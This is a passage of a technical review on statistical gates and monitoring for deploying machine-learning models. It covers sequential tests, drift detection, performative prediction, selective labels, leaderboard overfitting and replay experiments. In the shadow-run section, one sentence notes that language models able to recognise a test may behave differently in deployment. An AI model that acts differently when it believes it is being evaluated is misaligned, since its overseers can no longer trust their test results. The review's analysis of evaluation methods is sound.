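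The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 5%, that is 20. If a fair game let the stake reach 20 in more than 5% of runs, a bettor who always quit at 20 would finish with more than the starting stake of 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that a fair game ever reaches 20 to 5%, so the team can check after every case and continue for as long as it likes.

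In the earlier example of a model with a stated reliability of 90%, the stake is 2.6 after 33 right predictions out of 40, well short of an alarm. After 328 out of 400, it is almost 79,000. If the model's true reliability were 82%, the alarm would go off after about 115 cases on average, so the team would seldom need all 400.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of an error is at most 10% on each case, whatever happened on earlier ones. Repeated predictions about the same patient can break this condition. The team must also wait until each outcome is final before entering it.

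A fixed bet can also miss small failures. With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if the model is wrong more than about 14.5% of the time. If the true error rate is 12%, it exceeds the promised limit, but the stake usually shrinks. Practical methods therefore adjust the size of the bet using earlier results, or spread the stake across several sizes. Even so, smaller failures take longer to detect. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in the model's loss. With the fixed bet above, a model wrong 30% of the time would cause an alarm after about 25 cases.

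### Monitoring a model for months

A promised error rate usually comes from a finite test set, so it is uncertain too. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by raising an alarm only when

lower bound on live loss > upper bound on test loss + tolerance

Sequential methods, including ones based on betting, give a lower bound on live error that stays valid however often the team checks it. The alarm goes off when this bound exceeds the upper bound on test error by more than a set tolerance, which is the largest deterioration the team is willing to ignore. In one simulation with 1,000 test cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured test error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on live error therefore had to exceed the measured test error by about 7.5 points. With a smaller test set, the gap would have to be even larger to set off the alarm.

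Podkopaev and Ramdas's method ignores harmless changes. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits and watched for a 10% rise in the error of a model trained on clean images. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently harmed the model's accuracy, though to a person this was arguably the mildest distortion. An alarm based on how different the images looked would have been a poor guide to how much accuracy the model had lost.

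The method works when outcomes arrive late or are known for only some cases, but it needs a loss with a fixed maximum. Ordinary log loss has no maximum, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, a gate can instead use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and never exceeds 1.

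A long good record can also hide a later decline. If the model in the betting example is wrong 10% of the time for 400 cases, the stake typically falls below one millionth of its starting value. If the error rate then rises to 18%, the bettor needs more than 600 further cases on average to recover the loss and set off the alarm.

The usual solution is to start a new bet at every case and combine the bets. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) sets out two ways to combine them. If the weights on all the bets add up to at most 1, an alarm threshold of 1/α still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. But bets that start late must then have very small weights, so they are slow to raise an alarm. If every bet may have full weight, the test reacts faster, but it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm. With an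 alarm threshold of 20,000, for example, the first false alarm comes after at least 20,000 cases on average.

WATCH ranks each new error by size against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the test bets against this. Ordinary tests of this type raise an alarm at any change, even a harmless one. WATCH reweights the earlier cases to match the new inputs, so it can adapt to a mild shift. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work.

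Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of American medical spending. After the 500th case, they changed the mix of people without making the model's prediction ranges less reliable. The ordinary test raised needless alarms, but WATCH did not. When they instead changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, WATCH needed 116 cases on average to detect the change, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, with both limited to a 1% false-alarm rate. WATCH was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets.

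Most of that advantage disappeared when the two methods had to guarantee only an average time before a false alarm. WATCH then needed 102 cases on the medical data and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 111, while on bicycle hire data they were practically equal. The methods also differ in what they test: Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests whether the loss has risen, and WATCH tests whether its pattern has changed. The researchers created the shifts themselves, so the delays are a guide to the methods' relative speed but not to how long a real hospital would wait.

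The theory is still developing. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after four versions of the paper because it lacked a necessary condition. They report that the experiments are unaffected. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's method as its benchmark and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner without raising more false alarms.

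### Estimates made without outcomes

A team that can't wait for outcomes can compare live inputs with test inputs. One common measure, the population stability index, divides an input into bands and adds up

(live share − test share) × ln(live share / test share)

over all the bands. If older patients rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the index is 0.42. Many practitioners treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

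The index measures how much the mix has changed but not how the change affects the model's error. With the error rates given earlier, 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, this shift raises the model's error from 8% to 12.5%. If younger patients instead rise from 20% to 50%, the index is again 0.42, but the error falls from 17% to 12.5%. A gate based on the index would treat both shifts the same way.

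Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, and its probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of those answers should be right. But this method assumes calibration, which an outcome gate is supposed to check. The candidate that was right on 328 of 400 cases (82%) had stated 90% each time, so the method would have overestimated its accuracy by 8 percentage points.

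Recalibrating the model on old outcomes helps only while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a new microbe doubles the risk of sepsis in children, but the children arrive with the same recorded ages and vital signs as before. The model will make the same predictions with the same confidence. Since neither the inputs nor the predictions have changed, no calculation based only on them can detect the higher risk.

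Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a gate from measures of this kind. It addresses a narrower problem, which is whether a model updated on new data will do worse on the original kind of case. A hospital might retrain a model on images from a new scanner, for example, and still need it to work on images from the old one. The gate score is

distance between the two models' outputs + (new model's sensitivity × distance between old and new inputs)

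Sensitivity means how much the new model's loss can change when an input changes slightly. A higher score predicts more harm.

Anjidani and colleagues tested the gate on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They took a model trained on photographs, made 20 candidate updates by training it further on sketches, and measured how much worse each candidate did on photographs. The gate score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with this harm, where 1 means a perfect match in order. When they counted an update as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than 0.13, the score had an AUROC of 1.0, meaning every harmful update scored higher than every safe one.

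This is a good result on a small and favourable test. A simple measure based on the models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.980. Twenty candidates contain at most 100 pairs of one harmful and one safe update, so the gate's advantage over that measure is at most two pairs. A perfect AUROC means only that some cutoff would have separated the two groups, but a working gate needs a cutoff before anyone knows which updates are harmful. The theory behind the score limits the size of the change in loss, not its direction, so a candidate much better than the old model could also get a high score.

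The gate's main limitation is that it assumes covariate shift. This is reasonable for DomainNet, where the correct label for a dog is the same in a photograph or a sketch. It is much less safe for readmissions or prices, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes a year later. Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that the gate has no formal guarantee in such cases. They also measured harm on held-out photographs rather than live cases, so the experiment doesn't show that the gate can predict a gap between test and live results.

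Another of their experiments shows that input distance alone can mislead. They gradually added labelled paintings to the training data, choosing them to bring the two sets of inputs closer together. As the number of paintings rose from 50 to 250, the measured distance fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in loss on photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48 as the model's outputs moved further from those of the original model.

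### Limited release and rollback

If outcomes arrive quickly, a team can release the candidate to a small share of users and withdraw it at the first reliable sign of harm. Lindon and colleagues describe how Netflix does this with new versions of its software. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, and compares the two groups with a sequential test as the data arrive. Because assignment is random, a busy evening or a network fault affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the software.

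In one release, the engineers monitored the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. They compared the whole distribution of delays, not just the average, because a few very long waits can drive users away while barely changing the average. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the test detected a problem after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped films from playing on several types of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier tests would have taken at least 30 minutes to detect either problem.

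Lindon and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the method, so the cases are not evidence of how often it works. They do show that a sequential gate can stop a faulty release after it has affected only a small group of users for seconds. The decision was only partly automatic. The software determined when the evidence was strong enough and alerted the developers, but Lindon and colleagues don't describe it reversing the release by itself. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes halting the release and returning to the previous version as the usual next step at streaming companies. Uber has automated this step for new features in its app, so software can start the rollback when it detects a decline.

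Netflix's engineers set the largest difference they consider unimportant. A version passes once the test can rule out any larger difference. This rule also limits how long the test can run.

Sequential tests also rely on assumptions. Lindon and colleagues assume that events such as successful starts arrive at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a test lasting seconds but less so when a device is rarely used and the test needs days of data. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms when a measure, such as total listening time, keeps changing for the same user.

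A limited release gives much less protection when outcomes take a long time to arrive. Suppose the Yunlin hospital used a new model for one in ten of its discharges, or about six patients a day, and the model had the 18% error rate from the betting example. The test would need about 115 outcomes, which would take 20 days of discharges and another 30 days for the last outcomes to be known. By then the hospital would have used the model for nearly 300 patients.

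## When the outcomes themselves mislead the gate

Every test described so far treats the recorded outcome as the correct answer. But acting on a prediction can change what happens, and some outcomes never become known. A team may also try so many candidates that one passes by luck, or record something other than what it cares about. Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces only the risk of a candidate passing by luck.

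### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of returning to hospital and another 100 patients a 20% risk. Nurses follow up the first group and halve its risk, so 20 patients return from each group. The first group has 20 fewer returns than predicted, a gap of about four standard errors, and the model's AUROC drops from 0.62 to 0.50, the score of a random ranking. A gate based on these measures would withdraw the model, even though the follow-up it prompted prevented 20 returns.

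The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to use a model to predict how long each patient will live, and to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

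Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, only 30 of that group survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

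Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUROC can mean either benefit or harm, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. They assume two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A calibration check would catch the radiotherapy model, which predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% survived, but it would also reject the useful readmission model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated in use, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed treatment only where that did not affect the outcome. A model can therefore be well calibrated after deployment and still be useless for treatment decisions, and a gate that requires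 good calibration will favour such models.

After retraining, calibration can also hide harm. If the centre retrains its model on the new outcomes, the model will predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 30% of them will survive. The predictions will be perfectly calibrated, but the patients will still go without a treatment that would help them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. They measure a model by its performative risk:

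PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the outcomes that occur when people act on model θ

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes of its own use produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this from being performatively optimal, which means having the lowest performative risk of any model. In their example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

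A version of their coin-toss model illustrates the difference. Suppose that at a neutral interest rate, 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would default. Through its effect on the interest rate, every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% raises the real risk by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2. A model that predicts 70% and 30% then produces default rates of 74% and 26%. Repeated retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the outcomes.

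A model that predicts 83% and 17% produces default rates of 77% and 23%. It is poorly calibrated, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when default rates are more extreme. A gate that compared these scores in live use would select the model that causes more of the risky borrowers to default.

Stable models may also be fairly easy to reach. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to one if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model change the outcomes only slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends these guarantees to a much wider range of problems. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape events and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell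 apart from the true outcomes.

### Shadow runs and randomised holdouts

In a shadow run, no one acts on the candidate model's predictions, so they can't change the outcomes. The run uses some computing and delays the benefits of a good model. But existing care still affects the results. If doctors already spot and treat the patients the candidate flags, its correct warnings will look like false alarms.

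A shadow run also can't show how people will act on the predictions. The radiotherapy model would pass, because during the run every patient would still get treatment and half of those with fast-growing tumours would survive, as predicted. The run also relies on the model behaving the same way in testing and in deployment, and language models that can recognise a test may not.

To learn the effect of using a model, a team needs to know what would have happened without it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case where no model is used. A randomised holdout provides this comparison by withholding the model's predictions for a random share of cases after release.

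Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a predicted 40% risk of returning, and it withholds the prediction for 100 of them. Of those 100, 40 return, which matches the prediction. Nurses follow up the other 900, and 180 of them (20%) return, so acting on the prediction helps. Follow-up would also have prevented about 20 of the 40 returns in the holdout group. As the benefit becomes clearer, the holdout becomes harder to justify, but ending it removes the only comparison group whose outcomes follow-up hasn't changed.

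Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen clinicians can see the model's predictions and others can't. This reduces the chance that what a clinician learns from the model about one patient will affect the care of a patient in the comparison group, but it requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If 20 clinicians treat 100 patients each, and the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician is only 0.02, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. Comparing outcomes before and after release is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

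### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases the defendant.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. A candidate model would have approved 500 of those 600, of whom 20 defaulted, and 100 applicants whom the lender rejected. If those 100 had all repaid, the candidate's default rate would have been 3.3%, and if they had all defaulted, it would have been 20%. The lender can't learn from these records which system is better, even if it waits for years.

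D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such cases an ambiguous set. He explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for measuring how much can be learned despite the missing outcomes. If a trial randomly gives some loan officers a model's advice, the lender can measure exactly how much the advice improves or worsens their decisions, given a cost for each kind of error. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike, so the numbers of approvals and defaults are enough. For a model that would decide alone, the lender can calculate only a range, whose width with a single group of officers is

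(1 + c) × share of applicants whom people rejected and the model would approve

Here c is the cost of rejecting a good applicant divided by the cost of approving a bad one. In the example the share is 10%, so if the two errors cost the same, the range spans the cost of 200 bad loans per 1,000 applicants. Combining data from strict and lenient officers can narrow the range.

Testing only on approved applicants also tends to make a model look too good. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that an earlier model rated these applicants the least risky, so they do not represent everyone who applies. The researchers could check this because a real lender had approved some loans at random. They found that tests on ordinary approved applicants gave misleading results about methods meant to correct the bias.

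Hospitals have the same problem with diagnoses. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only patients who also had an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, have a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 30% of the patients with echocardiograms have the disease, 77% of the model's warnings about them will be correct. If the hospital uses the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, and 5% of them have the disease, only 30% of its warnings will be correct.

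### Off-policy estimates and random audits

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its officers at random. The most lenient officer approves 90 in every 100, and a strict one approves 70, of whom 7 default. Removing the 20 applicants the model rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 90 leaves 70. If 5 of those defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. This requires no new loans, but it can't evaluate a model that approves a larger share of applicants than the most lenient officer does.

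Off-policy estimation uses records of past decisions to estimate what a different decision rule would have achieved. One method gives more weight to the kinds of case that are under-represented in the records. If a lender approved 20 of 200 similar applicants and 4 defaulted, each approved applicant counts as ten, and the estimated default rate for the group is 20%. The standard error is 9 percentage points, compared with 3 if the lender had approved all 200.

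The estimate will be biased if the officers chose those 20 for reasons not in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders that manually reject applicants with a court judgment for debt, even when the model would accept them. If the lender approved none of the 200, there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every factor that influenced the decisions.

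A doubly robust estimate adds a second model that predicts the missing results, and it is unbiased if either the weights or that model is correct. Kozodoi and colleagues consider it hard to use in credit scoring because rejected applicants provide no results to build the second model from. They instead draw possible outcomes for these applicants many times, based on prior knowledge of how often such people default, and average the resulting scores. Their results suggest that using this method to set approval rates would raise profits by about 8%, but the method depends on the prior knowledge being roughly right.

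The most direct remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. Suppose the lender approves a random 50 of the 100 people whom only the candidate would approve, and 5 default. The candidate's overall default rate then probably lies between 4% and 7%, a much narrower range than the earlier 3.3% to 20%. The new range still includes the incumbent's 5%, so even after making five bad loans, the lender needs a larger sample to reach a decision.

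Such audits are reasonable for small loans, and a hospital could give echocardiograms to a random sample of patients who would not normally get them. Releasing a random sample of defendants whom a judge considers dangerous is much harder to defend. Audits also don't stop predictions from affecting outcomes. If the lender charges the audited borrowers a high interest rate because of their predicted risk, the rate itself may cause some of them to default.

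### Passing by luck after many attempts

In the earlier example, a model with a true reliability of 85% had only a 5% chance of passing a gate that required 352 correct predictions out of 400. If a team tests 50 such models on the same outcomes, and their errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. The highest score among the 50 will average about 89%. Variants of one model usually share many errors, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

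The problem gets worse when developers use each score to design the next attempt. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the public rankings of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 4,000 scored answers and 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61% by a rough calculation, but it does no better than chance on any other questions.

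The Ladder is a rule that limits what developers can learn from the scores. When a candidate beats the best previous score by a set margin, the system publishes its score. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so developers can't tell whether a failed attempt was slightly better or slightly worse than the one before. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. That margin is too small for a deployment gate, because a candidate no better than the incumbent would pass about 16% of the time, even on its first attempt.

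Blum and Hardt's version left only a small bias in the simulated attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it prevented overfitting. Their worst-case guarantee is weak at this scale, since with 4,000 outcomes and 100 candidates it allows the published score to be wrong by about 20 percentage points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of outcomes needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A company could face the same difficulty if many teams share one gate and pool what they learn.

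Fresh outcomes are a stronger safeguard. The team can use old outcomes to choose the best of its 50 candidates, freeze that model, and test it once on cases that arrive afterwards. The chance of admitting a model that is right 85% of the time is then 5% again. Yunlin would need about a week to collect 400 new discharges, and another 30 days for the last outcomes. The team also needs to limit the number of attempts, because 50 separate tests on fresh outcomes would again carry a 92% chance of at least one false pass. Requiring 360 correct predictions would reduce this to about 10%, but would also block 46% of the models that are right 90% of the time.

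### Records that measure the wrong thing

The Yunlin hospital counts patients as readmitted only if they return to the same hospital, so it records those readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted. Proxies like this are common. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of estimating how much care people need from what their care costs, and recommends that dataset publishers disclose such substitutions.

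*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses arrests as a measure of criminal behaviour. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input can predict the resulting arrest rates of 10% and 5% perfectly, and it will score better than a model that gives everyone the same risk. The gate would admit the first model, although people in the two neighbourhoods offend at the same rate.

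No amount of outcome data of the same kind can reveal this error. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Researchers can compare the record with another measure, such as a survey in which people report their own offences, but that measure may also be biased. A dedicated study is more reliable and usually much more expensive.

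Sometimes the outcome is a grade given by a person or another model. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers from either model, but accepts 10% of the incumbent's wrong answers and 50% of the candidate's, because the candidate's mistakes are more persuasive. If the incumbent is right 80% of the time and the candidate 75%, the incumbent will score 78% and the candidate 84%. The less accurate model scores higher, and testing more answers only makes its lead look more certain.

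*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tests whether language models grade answers about global health as people do. It classes a model as equivalent to the human consensus if there is a 95% probability that the difference between them is within limits set in advance, and otherwise as lenient, harsh or inconclusive. A grader could pass such a test on average and still favour one candidate, so it needs to be checked separately on each model the gate compares. In the example, experts could regrade 100 randomly chosen answers that the grader had accepted from each model. They would find about 97 of the incumbent's correct and 85 of the candidate's. This takes 200 expert judgments, and it works only if the experts are not persuaded by the same mistakes as the grader.

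## Replay experiments with gates

A replay in date order gives the gate each outcome only when a live system would have received it. Researchers can then rerun the same period without the gate.

### A week's trial before each replacement

*Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, by Aditya Dutta of Emory University, replays a gate called Shadow Before Swap on futures contracts for eight cryptocurrencies. Every 30 seconds, a model uses the buy and sell orders waiting on the Binance exchange to estimate the probabilities that the price will be lower, roughly unchanged or higher in five minutes. Dutta kept 48 models, one for each combination of currency, contract type and random seed.

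On each scheduled date, the software copies the incumbent model, retrains the copy on the previous 28 days, and runs both models on the next week's data. Both keep making small adjustments as outcomes arrive. Under a paired rule, the retrained copy, called the candidate, replaces the incumbent only if its average log loss over that week is at least 0.0001 lower. The next candidate starts as a copy of whichever model wins.

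Since each decision affects all later candidates, Dutta reran the whole history under three other policies. The first, scheduled replacement, puts every retrained model into service immediately. The second, always promoting, admits every candidate after the same one-week wait as the gate, so comparing it with the gate separates the value of the decision from the value of the wait. The third, never refitting, keeps the small adjustments but never fully retrains the model.

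Dutta chose the rule using data from February to August 2025, then tested it unchanged on the following 48 weeks. The gate admitted 114 of 528 candidates, or 22%.

| Policy without the gate | Reduction in log loss with the gate | 95% interval | Weeks in which the gate did better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scheduled replacement | 0.147% | 0.114% to 0.175% | 39 of 48 |
| Always promoting | 0.076% | 0.052% to 0.098% | 34 of 48 |
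| Never refitting | 0.043% | 0.030% to 0.055% | 38 of 48 |

About half of the gate's advantage over scheduled replacement came from the week-long wait, since promoting every new model after a week also beat replacing the old one immediately.

These gains are consistent but very small. A model that gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would have a log loss of 1.099. Judging from Dutta's figures, the real models scored about 1.063, only slightly better than guessing. The gate lowered log loss by 0.000455 compared with never refitting, which raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome, about 34.5%, by less than 0.02 percentage points. Dutta does not claim that this would produce a trading profit, which would also depend on fees and the prices at which orders were filled.

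The gate also made 414 fewer replacements than always promoting, and each replacement might have needed a review and a staged release. But never refitting avoided all 528 replacements and the retraining, and its log loss was only 0.043% worse.

The size of the margin hardly mattered. With no margin, the gate admitted 122 candidates and did very slightly better against all three policies. With five times the original margin, it admitted 97 and did slightly worse.

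### Why a weak ranking can be enough

The one-week trial was a mediocre predictor of a candidate's later value. Over 288 decisions in the last 26 weeks, a candidate's gain in the trial had a rank correlation of 0.52 with its gain over the following three weeks, and the two gains had the same sign 74% of the time. The TRACE gate score ranked its candidates much better, though in a small and favourable test.

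A gate can still be useful at this level of accuracy if its mistakes fall mostly on candidates that make little difference. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 40 would each improve a service by 2 points, 40 would each harm it by 1 point, and 20 would each harm it by 10 points. Admitting all of them loses 160 points, and admitting none changes nothing. A gate that stops all 20 of the worst candidates, and classifies 27 of the 40 correctly in each of the other groups, makes 74 correct decisions and gains 41 points. If its 26 mistakes were instead spread across the three groups in proportion to their size, it would lose about 3 points.

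In a stress test, Dutta applied the same retraining method to a type of neural network that it didn't suit. Most of the retrained models looked good on their validation data but did very badly on the following weeks. Scheduled replacement ended with a log loss of 12.65 and always promoting with 15.87, both far worse than guessing. The gate rejected 236 of 240 candidates and avoided these losses, ending with 1.0714, but never refitting did about as well, with 1.0712.

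The number of candidates overstates the amount of evidence, because all 528 come from only 11 rounds of retraining 48 models, and the models in each round faced the same market. Dutta partly allows for this by calculating the intervals from blocks of four consecutive weeks instead of from the 13 million individual forecasts.

### Bad candidates make a gate look good

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* examines how a gate's value depends on its candidates. Its models classify network connections as attacks or harmless. When an alarm indicates that the traffic has changed, the system trains a candidate on recent data. The gate then tests the candidate and the incumbent on 32 recent labelled connections, half of them attacks, and admits the candidate if it scores at least as high. A stricter version rejects ties. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on attacks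 and on harmless connections.

In one experiment on ToN-IoT, a public dataset, the candidates varied while the gate stayed the same. At first, each candidate had a quarter of the incumbent's training data and had to use the incumbent's input scaling. Admitting every candidate lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points compared with never updating, and the gate did 5.56 points better than admitting everything. When the candidates could scale their own inputs, admitting all of them raised accuracy by 1.03 points, and the gate added only 0.64 points. In a separate set of runs, where candidates also had as much training data as the incumbent, the gate added 0.01 points.

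The first experiment alone would have made the gate seem essential, but its value came almost entirely from handicaps that the researchers could have removed. A gate can still help, because real teams also build poor candidates without knowing it. However, when a replay shows a large benefit, the main cause may be the poor quality of its candidates.

Making up for a candidate's lack of training data can also require more labels than adding a gate. On a second dataset, where the traffic did not change, admitting every candidate trained on little data lowered accuracy by 1.70 points. The strict gate reduced the loss to 0.03 points. Giving each candidate as much data as the incumbent also solved the problem, but took 2,976 more labels per candidate, compared with 32 for the gate. Even 32 labels can take a lot of work to collect. If one connection in 100 is an attack, somebody has to inspect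 about 1,600 connections to find 16 attacks.

A test on 32 connections can't detect a difference of one or two percentage points, because each connection counts for about three. The strict gate succeeded mostly by rejecting nearly every candidate. It admitted about one candidate every four runs, while the policy without a gate admitted 3.7 per run. Keeping the incumbent was the right decision because the traffic didn't change.

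The same habit can be harmful when the incumbent fails. The researchers created the changes in these experiments by gradually mixing new traffic into old, but they also ran 13 replays of real traffic in its original order. In all 13, admitting every candidate did at least as well as never updating. On several streams, new kinds of attack reduced the incumbent's balanced accuracy to 49–72%, and retraining recovered 14 to 44 points. The 32-label gates usually preserved 73–100% of that recovery. A much more cautious gate, with a formal limit on false passes, preserved at most 9%.

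### Deciding without labels

The intrusion study also defines a gate that needs no labels for recent traffic. The gate admits a candidate if it disagrees with the incumbent on at least 15% of recent connections. A candidate would therefore pass if it misclassified 15% of those connections and the incumbent classified that same 15% correctly.

The study's main comparison covers two other label-free rules, which estimate each model's current accuracy from its stated confidence. One came within half a point of the 32-label gate in five of six tests, and the sixth was inconclusive. The other fell 2.67 and 0.58 points behind the 32-label gate in two of the three tests with changing traffic. A label-free rule can therefore work about as well as a small labelled sample, but a team can't tell in advance whether its rule will.

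The alarms were a poor basis for replacing a model. Across 250 alarms in the first set-up, the size of the measured change in the traffic had almost no correlation with how much a new model would help. The incumbent's recent accuracy was a much better guide. The lower it was, the more a replacement helped, with a correlation of about −0.7. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a less accurate model leaves more room for improvement. Even so, it is a reason to base the decision on accuracy measured against outcomes and to use an alarm only as a signal to check the model.

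### Corrections that worked only in validation

A candidate can also be a small correction to a working model. *RAEGL* (Guo, 2026) tests a gate for forecasts about individual countries, where a correction for a particular group of countries may fit past data well and then fail. If a correction doesn't pass the gate, the original model's forecasts stay unchanged.

The gate uses four successive periods of data. Guo trains the model and the possible corrections on the first, chooses the best correction on the second, decides whether to admit it on the third, and checks that decision on the fourth. The correction must improve the forecasts in the second period. In the third, it must improve them overall by at least a fixed margin, and also in each year.

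The correction must also do better than chance. Guo shuffles the group labels among the countries within each year, repeats the whole search for the best correction, and records how much the correction it finds appears to help. After 1,000 shuffles, the real correction passes if no more than about 5% of the shuffled ones appear to help at least as much. Guo repeats the search because trying many corrections makes it more likely that one will appear to help by luck.

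One test measured errors in predictions of the annual growth of countries' carbon emissions, using the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). The correction that did best in validation, on data from 2013 to 2016, sorted countries into four groups and lowered the error by 0.0115. On data from 2017 to 2020, it raised the error by 0.096, from 11.065 to 11.161, which is about eight times the reduction in validation. A second, weaker correction lowered the error by 0.0017 in validation and then raised it by 0.024, though that increase could be due to chance.

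Guo credits falling back to the original model with avoiding both losses, but the 0.01 margin alone explains only one of them. It blocked the second correction but would have admitted the first, which did more harm. Guo did not run the full gate on this test because the data had no separate period for the gate's decision. The gate's other checks might have stopped the first correction, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have.

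Guo ran the full gate on forecasts of energy use per unit of economic output in 199 countries. A correction for world regions narrowly passed the shuffling test, with a p-value of 0.049. But its gain in the third period was only 0.00012, below the margin of 0.0003, and it made the forecasts worse in one of the two years, so the gate kept the original model. In the final period, the correction would have lowered the error by 0.00009, or 0.17%, with better forecasts for 105 countries and worse ones for 94. If that gain is real, this was a false block that lost very little accuracy, but the 95% interval for the gain includes zero.

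As a percentage, that blocked gain is slightly larger than the gate's biggest average benefit reported by Dutta, 0.147%, though the two experiments use different measures of error. Guo's margin is about 0.5% of the model's error, while Dutta's is about 0.01% of its log loss. Both margins are judgements about how large a gain is worth having, rather than calculations based on the consequences of errors.

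With all its checks in place, the gate admitted no corrections in any of the tests on real data that Guo reports. A rule that never allowed corrections would have had the same results, so these tests can't show that the gate recognises a good correction. In Guo's simulations, which do include good corrections, the gate admitted 97.2% of corrections when the differences between groups were strong and stable, and none when they changed quickly. However, the simulations used a modified version of the gate's rule.

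### A result above the target that still fails

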